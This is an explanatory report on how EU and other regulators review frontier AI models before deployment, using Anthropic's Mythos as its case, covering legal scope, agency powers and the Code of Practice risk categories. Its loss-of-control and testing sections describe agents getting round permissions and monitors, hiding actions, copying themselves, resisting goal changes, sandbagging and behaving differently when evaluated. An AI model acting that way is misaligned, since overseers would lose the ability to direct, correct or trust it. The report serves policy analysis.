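# Security concerns regulators raise about frontier AI models and how they are addressed before deployment

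## What regulators review and when a model counts as deployed

Developers, government testers and regulators review frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, before they reach users. The review deals mainly with security: whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, whether it could escape its developer's control, and whether a thief could copy it. The European Union has the most detailed rules, in its 2024 AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that develop these models. Other governments use other tools, such as export controls in the United States and voluntary testing in Britain.

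The European rules were a poor fit for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic, an American developer, announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to about 40 large technology companies so that they could repair their products first. None was from outside the United States, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic over risks of AI model Mythos*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, could tell reporters only that officials had met Anthropic once, had "received certain information" and would meet it again. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Britain was already running its own tests, while European authorities had almost no insight into the model.

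The dispute did not settle whether European authority over a model begins when a company trains it, when the first customers use it, or when someone in the EU can obtain it. It also did not settle what European officials could do before that point about a model whose users might attack networks in any country.

### The stages at which a model can do harm

A model poses two dangers even during training and testing, when it is on its developer's own computers and outsiders cannot misuse it. Someone could steal it by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It may also act on systems outside the test if testers connect it to tools or networks. To precede these dangers, a review would have to start before training ended, a period that EU law mostly does not regulate. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus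 on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Next, staff often use the model inside the company to write software or run experiments, so it handles real systems and data before any customer has seen it. In the EU, this can count as deployment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market through internal use if the internal process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that used an unreleased model to run a service for European customers might therefore have to give the EU an assessment before announcing the model. How much internal use is "essential" is a matter of judgment.

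The phrase "before deployment" is most ambiguous when a company gives only selected customers access to a model. The company may call this a preview, but the legal test is whether the model has been placed on the market. Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act defines that as first making a model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Under these definitions, supplying 40 American companies would not count as placing a model on the market, but supplying one European company could, because neither definition sets a minimum number of customers.

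*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act also applies where people use an AI system's output in the Union. (Project Glasswing is Anthropic's name for the programme of selected partners.) It finds it unclear whether an attack on European software would bring a model under the Act if nobody in Europe could access that model. The wording favours Anthropic, because the rule on output, Article 2(1)(c), refers to AI systems, meaning the products built around a model. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) refers only to placing on the Union market. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) takes the output rule to cover models as well, so the narrower reading is open to dispute.

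CMS also thought that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing, since Glasswing was unlikely to count as testing in real-world conditions. This argument seems weaker. The partners received the model to find and fix flaws in software that people were using. If that was not real-world testing, it was most likely because the partners were putting the model to ordinary productive use, which the exemption does not mention, rather than testing it. The issue would matter for any future programme of this kind with European members.

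Most people use "deployment" to mean general release, when the developer offers the model through an app, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Millions of people may then try to misuse the model, but the developer still runs it and can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or switch it off.

A developer that releases the weights gives up those options. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and a later order to withdraw the model cannot remove those copies. The review before release is therefore the last one that can prevent harm. The AI Act exempts many open-source developers from its documentation duties, but the European Commission notes that the exemption does not cover models in the Act's strictest class.

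Distinguishing between "before" and "after" deployment also assumes that a model stays much the same once it is released. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on this assumption and on another, that a model's limits can be defined at deployment. They call both brittle for AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and accounts that people give it later. The Commission also treats a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so a stronger version may arrive after the "first" making available has already happened. The duties continue through such changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, but a regulator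 who waits for a new market launch may never see one.

### Who can test a model and who can stop it

The bodies involved in the Mythos affair had very different powers, and news reports tended to run them together.

The AI Office is a regulator, but every reference to it in the AI Act means the Commission (Article 3(47)). It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, as a last resort, have a model taken off the EU market. Before the amendments of July 2026, a chatbot and its underlying model could have different supervisors. The amendments made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. National authorities supervise most other systems. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission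 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and its national counterparts help defend networks. They cannot forbid the release of a model like Mythos, but they want to see it to learn which flaws attackers will soon find. Without access, they could not judge the announcement. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* reports that the Dutch agency called the impact of the flaws "difficult to verify without technical details".

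ENISA's access depended on Anthropic, which decided at the end of May to let the agency join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA got a later model, Mythos 5, only in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

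The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government laboratory that tests frontier models but cannot prohibit them. It had access to Mythos in April, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the government had "taken action based on our findings". Such access depends on good relations with the developer and can lapse. Techzine reported in September that ENISA had not received the newer version, Mythos 5.1, and cited an insider as saying that AISI had not received it either.

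The US Commerce Department exercised the strongest power of the year, though it has no AI statute. It administers export controls, and a government directive under those controls barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. Even its own employees outside the United States could not use them until the government lifted the restriction on June 30, according to Techzine. The directive was based on who might use the models and did not require a finding that they had failed a safety test. It also delayed access for the Europeans who had been requesting it since spring.

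European governments keep comparable freedom on national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves responsibility for it with the member states, so their security services may study a model, or warn against it, under national law.

### How a model enters the EU's strictest class

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most developers show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

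Two definitions in Article 3 determine which models belong to the class. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the best general-purpose models have shown so far. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Because the first definition is relative, the threshold rises as the best models improve, and a model that was once at the frontier may fall below it.

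Since capability is hard to measure before a model exists, the Act starts from a quantity that developers know in advance. It presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers do with decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

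6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

slightly above the line. The Commission uses a figure a hundred times lower, 10²³, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose in the first place.

Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, because a developer with better methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but doing so does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the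 model crossed the threshold.

In May 2026 The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the AI Office had not yet used its power to designate models as systemic risks. This mattered less than it might seem, because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk without being designated. Designating Mythos also would not have settled the harder question of whether Anthropic had placed it on the Union market.

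A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the threshold or once it becomes known that it will. The second trigger matters more for review before release, because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training text in advance and can usually do the multiplication above before training begins. The Commission therefore expects notice from companies that know they are developing one of the most advanced models, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

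This is in tension with the exemption for development before market placement. Article 3(3) adds to the tension by defining a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The provisions can be reconciled if the duty to notify applies to developers who intend to sell in the EU, which fits the Commission's FAQ, where it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a company that plans to keep a model in-house, or to offer it only in America, has a reasonable argument that it does not have to notify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its own interpretation, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the meaning.

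Entry into the class also does not determine what a safe model is. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that providers still partly define what "frontier" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The compute threshold is one of the few numbers the law itself sets.

The July 2026 revision of the Act did not change the rules for this class. The amending regulation leaves both definitions alone and does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold, the duty to notify and the duties that follow. The text on EUR-Lex shows that the Commission also keeps its power under Article 51(3) to adjust the threshold.

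### The two dates

Providers of general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The July 2026 amendments postponed many rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, but National Law Review points out that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

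Anthropic announced Mythos in the year between the EU's rules taking effect and the AI Office gaining the power to enforce them. If the company had placed the model on the EU market that April, it would have had to notify the EU and provide a risk assessment, but the Office could not have compelled it to hand over information or open the model to testing. During that year the Office had to ask for cooperation, which it did through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

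## The security concerns regulators raise

The AI Act defines systemic risk too broadly for a developer to know which dangers to look for in a new model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four that a company must assess if it signs the Code: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also search for others, such as risks to infrastructure or from a concentration of power. The Code treats the theft of a model's weights as something that can worsen the other risks, not as one of the four.

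### How a model could help an attacker

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model can add to this risk by giving more people the ability to carry out such attacks, or by making attacks by already capable people more damaging.

Almost every large program contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider read data or take over a machine. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then write an exploit, which is software that takes advantage of it. One flaw often gets an attacker through only one layer of a system, so a serious attack may need several in sequence. This work used to take years of specialist training. CERT-EU, the team that helps protect the EU's own institutions, assessed the new models in April 2026 in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt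 now*. It considered their ability to combine flaws into a working attack more dangerous than the number of flaws they find.

Defenders have little time to patch a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Once a manufacturer releases a patch, large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install it, according to CERT-EU, because they test it and plan how to undo it before using it on important systems. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. AI speeds up both comparing the versions and writing the exploit.

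CERT-EU takes its figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. In 2018 attackers needed 63 days on average to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, so an organisation that patched in 60 days would have finished just in time. The latest estimate is minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers exploit a flaw a week before its patch exists. An organisation that then takes 30 to 60 days to install the patch is exposed for 37 to 67 days.

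The average of minus seven days can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can pull it below zero even if attackers exploit most flaws only after the patch comes out. *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, a story by the news agency dpa on the yearly review by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reported an average of eight days, which would still leave a gap of 22 to 52 days. AI is speeding up attackers who were already outpacing defenders. Much of the acceleration came before Mythos, since CERT-EU was already citing the minus seven days in the month when Anthropic announced the model.

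It also adds to the repair backlog. HackerOne, the largest platform that pays people for reporting flaws, suspended new submissions to one of its programmes in April 2026 because AI-generated reports, some accurate and some worthless, had overwhelmed the people who sort them and the volunteers who repair open-source software. The makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had closed their reward programme in January for similar reasons.

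AI's ability to find software flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, describes the result as a "structural imbalance to the advantage of the attackers". The Commission considers installing patches a greater challenge than writing them. It cites an industry estimate that 98% of codebases (the source code of a product) contain open-source components, and that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure have a flaw of high or critical severity. One flaw in a shared component can therefore expose products from many different makers.

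This also complicates defensive programmes such as Project Glasswing. Whenever a partner fixes a flaw, attackers can study the patch, and customers who are slow to install it may be worse off for a while than if nobody had looked for the flaw.

### Why skill and scale are separate worries

When a model lowers the skill needed for an attack, more people can carry one out. CERT-EU gives the example of FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical ability. The group was briefly the world's most prolific user of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found that AI had generated much of the group's attack software.

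Scale is about how much one attacker can do. An AI agent that nearly always fails can still be dangerous if it makes thousands of attempts an hour. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempted break-in has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a person who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting in, while an agent that makes a thousand has a 63% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true for a single target, since a well-protected system tends to resist them all for the same reason. The assumption fits better when an attacker spreads the attempts over many organisations and does not care which one is breached.

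A model that patiently explains attacks would help beginners but do little for an experienced gang, while a model that only experts could operate would do the reverse. Refusing to explain attacks therefore mostly holds back beginners. Against experts, a developer gets more from limiting how much any one customer can do and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use.

CERT-EU points out that groups linked to governments have long searched for flaws on a scale most defenders cannot match. In its view, AI changes "who else can credibly operate at that tempo".

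### What authorities said about cyber attack in 2026

The Commission's Action Plan warns that malicious users will need less expertise, time and money for sophisticated attacks, and it tells operators of critical services to expect more frequent and larger-scale attacks. It also expects the most advanced abilities to spread. Only a few models have them now, but open-source models are catching up, and criminals will be able to use those without anyone's permission. CERT-EU thinks the most advanced exploitation skills will stay with closed models for longer. If both are right, a review that holds back one dangerous model gives defenders more time but does not remove the danger.

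Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that Mythos had "significant capabilities" and that its leap in cyber ability was linked to large gains in its other abilities, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Developers who improve a model's programming may therefore also improve its hacking ability, even without intending to. Sioli expected other models to reach this level soon and to strain Europe's capacity to defend itself. Her office had still not had access to Mythos, so its analysis could not have been based on its own tests.

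Germany's BSI was in a similar position in April. Its president, Claudia Plattner, had spoken with the developers but had not been able to test the model, according to dpa's *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She still took Anthropic's announcement seriously and expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026) reports that by August the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service expected more capable models to worsen the threat.

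In November the BSI raised its rating of the national situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", and gave AI and attacks through software flaws as the reason. The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) includes these changes from the previous reporting period:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Overall index of exposure, attacks and damage | up 50% |
| Exposed and vulnerable systems | up 117% |
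| Scans for flaws in systems reachable from the internet | up 57% |
| Attacks that exploit flaws | up 48% |
| New flaws and weaknesses | up 35% |
| New variants of malicious software sent by e-mail | down 20% |

Attackers are evidently moving from e-mail to exploiting software flaws, which is where the new models are strongest. But the BSI had already observed this shift for several years, and the index does not measure AI's contribution separately. The index also rose because individual ransom payments grew much larger and companies connected more devices to the internet.

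ENISA reached a similar judgment the same month, rating the threat to the EU in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial". Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reports that the agency blamed geopolitical instability as well as AI. According to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026), ENISA warned that AI was shortening the time before attackers exploit a flaw, although it also saw new opportunities for defence.

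Banking supervisors reacted within days of the Mythos announcement. Heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of major American banks at short notice to warn them about the model. Supervisors at the European Central Bank planned to question banks about it. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, told firms to prepare for the discovery of flaws that they would have to fix quickly. These supervisors have no say over a model's release, but they do supervise banks' ability to repair their systems in time, which was the subject of BaFin's advice.

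### Doubts about the alarm

Much of the early evidence came from the company selling the model. The Star reported in April that some observers thought Anthropic stood to gain from the hype. In May, it-sa 365 (2026), a German security industry platform, carried the harsher criticism that the published tests did not measure a model's real ability to find flaws and that the evidence was scientifically unsound.

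CERT-EU has evidence for concern that does not depend on Anthropic. Before the Mythos announcement, its staff had used publicly available models to build a system of AI agents that work through the stages of a professional security test. The system consistently found exploitable flaws in real applications and wrote patches for them, though CERT-EU gives no count. CERT-EU also cites a system from another company, AISLE, which found all twelve flaws disclosed in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, encryption software that experts had examined for years. None of this confirms Anthropic's own figures. The critics' other prediction, that rival developers would soon have comparable models, does not ease the concern.

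Better flaw-finding may also have little effect on many of the attacks Europe suffers. ENISA (2026) found that 51.3% of the activity it recorded in 2025 consisted of denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. Political activists often carried out these attacks, which require no undiscovered flaw. Phishing, which tricks people into giving up a password or opening a file, also remained common.

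Incident counts are a poor measure of damage, however. ENISA judged ransomware the most harmful kind of incident in the short term, and it attributed 60.4% of unauthorised access to exploited flaws. CERT-EU found that flaws in internet-facing software had been the most damaging way into the EU's own institutions for two years running. ENISA's figures also cover 2025, before Mythos existed, so they cannot show what attackers will do with similar models.

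The most persuasive doubt is whether regulators have their priorities right. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told the May hearing that Europe should "not forget to do the basics" while it examined new models. According to LaCasse, 21 of the 27 member states had by then passed laws to apply NIS2, a directive that obliges hospitals, energy companies and other essential services to manage cyber risks. Captain Compliance's *Europe’s AI Cyber Panic Is Missing the Harder Problem* goes further, arguing that access to a frontier model does not patch a municipal water system and that governments may mistake access for control. Captain Compliance has an interest in the matter because it sells privacy-compliance software, but the BSI, which has no such interest, reached a similar verdict. It found that many organisations greatly overestimated their resilience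 and were slow to take even basic measures. On 3 December Plattner repeated that German companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure were poorly protected, according to *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026).

Those who reply usually accept the point about basics but say the old pace is too slow. In *Preparedness can't wait*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Świeboda compares frontier models to drones, which made damaging attacks cheap. He expects wider access to the models within months and a surge of reported flaws, which would make quick patching the main task. CERT-EU also bases its advice on ordinary measures, such as removing unnecessary systems from the internet and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, but it wants critical flaws in exposed systems repaired within days.

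Reviewing models and improving basic defence therefore depend on each other. Delaying a release by three months does little for security unless hospitals and water companies patch their systems in that time.

### Who gains in the long run

Some specialists expect defenders to end up with the advantage. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that frontier AI was not "doomsday" for security and predicted "a pain situation for a few years", followed by a benefit to everyone. In the transcript of a Science Media Center press briefing that month, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026), a researcher argues that finding flaws is always good in principle, because AI did not put them into the software and each discovery potentially leaves one fewer. The researcher was worried, however, that models like Mythos do more than find flaws.

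CERT-EU also sees the surge in newly found flaws as the result of decades in which many manufacturers released products quickly, spent too little on securing them, and left customers to deal with the consequences. Fixing a flaw permanently stops attackers from exploiting it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, will require makers of connected products to build in security and handle flaws throughout a product's life.

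This works only if flaws are repaired faster than programmers and AI tools introduce new ones, and if customers install the repairs. That is plausible for a web browser that updates itself every few weeks, but much less so for an old industrial controller whose maker has gone out of business.

In the meantime, defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard the failures, while a defender has to check every report, including those a model has invented, and make sure that each fix does not break something else. Falling prices help both sides, since each generation of models has cut the cost of the same analysis by roughly a factor of ten. The long-run optimism of de Vries and CERT-EU is compatible with the authorities' alarm, which is mostly about the years in between.

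### Chemical and biological weapons

The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and it extends from the design of a weapon to its use. As with cyber attack, it includes both a significantly lower barrier to entry, which matters for someone who could not make a weapon today, and a significantly greater potential impact, which matters for someone who already could.

Regulators worry most that a model could make it easier for someone to cause mass harm. Doing so takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, and the difficulty of combining them has stopped most people who might have tried. A model can gather scattered knowledge, adapt it to one person's situation and help when something goes wrong, though it cannot supply materials or do laboratory work by itself. The extra ability a person gains, compared with working without the model, is called uplift.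 It depends heavily on what the person was missing. Someone with a laboratory and gaps in their knowledge could gain a lot, while someone with neither a laboratory nor training might gain little. Uplift is therefore hard to infer from a model's exam score, so researchers also run trials with human participants.

The Commission's Action Plan is about cybersecurity, but it also names biology as an area where general-purpose models are steadily improving and where misuse could endanger public health and public security. Biology deserves separate mention because an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. This case fits two of the features that the Code associates with systemic risks especially well: harm that is difficult to reverse and a few people causing disproportionate damage.

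Giving defenders early access to a model protects less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A company can give a cyber model to software makers first, and they can send a fix to millions of computers in days. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute, so preventing a model from giving dangerous help in the first place matters more.

Preventing misuse can also hinder medicine, because much of the knowledge involved has medical uses. The Code encourages developers to find methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and it acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. That principle is important here because attacks of this kind are so rare that past cases are little help in estimating how often AI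 would lead to one, and better statistics would come only after more attacks.

### Loss of control

The first two risks involve a person misusing a model, but loss of control can occur without a hostile user because the model itself acts against instructions. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems.

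A company may give an AI agent an ordinary task, along with the tools and accounts to complete it. If the agent meets an obstacle, such as a permission it lacks or a program that monitors it, it may look for a way around it when the underlying model puts finishing the task above following the rules. Usually the result is minor and staff can undo it. The danger is far more serious if the model can also hide what it has done, copy itself to other computers or alter the systems that staff would use to stop it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside their developers' control.

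The word "reliably" in the definition matters because a developer can partly lose control of a model. An off switch that works nine times out of ten is unreliable, even if the model has never harmed anybody.

Vetting customers does not reduce this risk, since a trustworthy customer's agent can still misbehave. Testing also becomes less dependable as models improve, because a model that can detect when it is being evaluated might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The Code lists this ability among those developers should consider.

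People still dispute how likely any of this is, and part of the dispute is about whether machines can want things. The Code largely avoids that question by putting "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks in its list of tendencies to look for, and by basing its definition only on whether people can still direct the model and turn it off. It is also the fullest European statement on the subject, because the cyber agencies and banking supervisors have mostly warned about people who misuse models.

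### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The copy keeps the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but further training can remove that habit and leave the model's full abilities available. CERT-EU calls this a well-established procedure for open-weight models.

A developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy and may not notice the theft for some time. Running a large model takes expensive computers, so governments and well-funded criminals are better able to use a stolen one, although they could pass copies on to others.

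The risk of theft may be greatest before release. During development, a company often keeps versions of a model with few or no safeguards, which leaves a thief less to remove. The Code counts these versions as part of the model whose risks the company must assess. Its term for theft, "exfiltration", covers copying by an outsider or by the model itself, so the same event can be both theft and loss of control.

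Plattner has been the bluntest European official about developers' own security. In October she accused the leading AI companies of lax cybersecurity and called the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026).

### Large-scale manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Its main concerns are long conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. A campaign that once needed hundreds of writers could use a model to hold a different conversation with each voter and adjust its approach based on what worked.

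ENISA found that groups that spread manipulated information, like criminals and state-linked hackers, continued to build AI into their operations in 2025. The effect of manipulation campaigns is much harder to measure than that of a break-in, because people change their minds for many reasons. It is also hard to separate persuasion from distortion, because talking someone out of a false belief takes some of the same skills as misleading them.

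### Capability, propensity and risk

The Code distinguishes between powerful models and dangerous ones, which public arguments about these dangers often treat as the same. It covers both capabilities, which are things a model can do, such as finding software flaws, and propensities, which are things it tends to do, such as deceiving users or ignoring the law. It also covers the circumstances in which people use the model, including its tools, its safeguards, the number of its users and how easily someone could steal it. Risk depends on all of these, because the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

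Suppose that one model finds flaws as well as the best human specialists, but runs only on isolated computers where twenty vetted employees use it under supervision. A second is much weaker, but anyone can download it and remove its refusals. With invented numbers, say the chance that an attacker gets hold of the first model in a given year is one in a thousand, and that the damage would then be €10 billion. The expected loss is

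0.001 × €10 billion = €10 million.

Say also that 200 criminal groups use the second model, and that each has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack that it could not have managed otherwise, at a cost of €5 million. The expected loss is

200 × 0.05 × €5 million = €50 million.

The weaker model carries five times the risk. A regulator might still worry more about the stronger one, because a single loss of €10 billion could do damage that many small losses would not, and because the stronger model's risk is low only because of its safeguards. If someone steals the weights, the one-in-a-thousand chance becomes a certainty.

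In a cyber attack, the human user intends harm, and the model's propensity to refuse is a safeguard that the attacker tries to remove. Loss of control may involve no intent to harm by anyone, and whether the model's abilities become dangerous depends on its own propensities.

Some of the conditions are entirely outside the developer's control. The Code's sources of risk include the balance between attack and defence, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse a model. A model that was acceptable can therefore become more dangerous within months, without any change to it, if more criminals learn to use it and hospitals fall further behind on security patches.

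## The developer's risk assessment and its report to the EU

The developer, not a public authority, carries out the main risk assessment of a new frontier model in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires this assessment but does not specify a method. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice provides one. Under this method, the developer looks for ways the model could cause serious harm, tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains that decision in a report to the AI Office.

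### Who follows the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI explained publicly how its safety work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

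A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and may show by other appropriate methods that it meets them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It will probably still have to explain how its methods compare with the Code. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, expects the Code to serve as a benchmark for companies that have not signed (*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, infers from these requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with all three of its chapters in another way.

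The Code's opening pages state that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations, so signing it does not prove compliance.

### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its models. The framework describes how the company assesses risks, which levels of risk it accepts and what protections it adds as its models become more dangerous. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

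While a model is still in training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the AI-testing organisation METR wrote for an imaginary developer, suggests testing each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, before new teams get access to the model, and before the model gets new tools. The company must do the full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market.

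The full assessment begins with a list of risks. The list always includes the four that the Code specifies, and the company adds others after looking at past incidents, similar models and any warnings from the AI Office. For each risk, the company then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. In a cyber scenario, for example, a criminal group might use the model to break into hospitals through a flaw in their remote-access software. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

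Next, the company gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. The rest comes from testing. A model can score below its ability because it refused the task, lacked a tool or deliberately underperformed, so the Code requires elicitation, which means bringing out everything the model can do. Testers must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the scenario would and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. They must also test without a fixed script to find unexpected abilities.

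The company then uses the evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Suppose it expects 50 criminal groups a year to try to misuse the model. It thinks that one in ten will get past the safeguards, and that 4% of those will carry out an attack they could not have managed otherwise. The expected number of additional attacks is

50 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.2 a year,

or one every five years. If three groups in ten get past the safeguards, the figure triples to 0.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the filters work, and the number of groups is largely a guess. Perhaps for this reason, the Code does not insist on figures. A company may simply rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

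### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that the company has defined beforehand. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable, and each of the four specified risks must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model passes the top tier, the company must therefore define a higher one. The company must also state in advance, at least in outline, which protections each tier calls for.

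In METR's template, a model reaches the sample cyber tier if, after elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The imaginary developer has to protect the weights against most attackers before it develops such a model. Before releasing it, the developer has to check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough for the tier and does not present the template as a recommendation.

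A model that scores just below a tier may still be too dangerous, because tests miss things. The Code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, for improvements after the test, and for safeguards that someone manages to get around. Say that a model succeeds half the time on three-hour challenges. The company knows that its past tests underestimated models by a factor of up to 1.5, and it expects better tools to double the model's reach before the next assessment. It would then treat the model as able to handle challenges of

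3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 hours,

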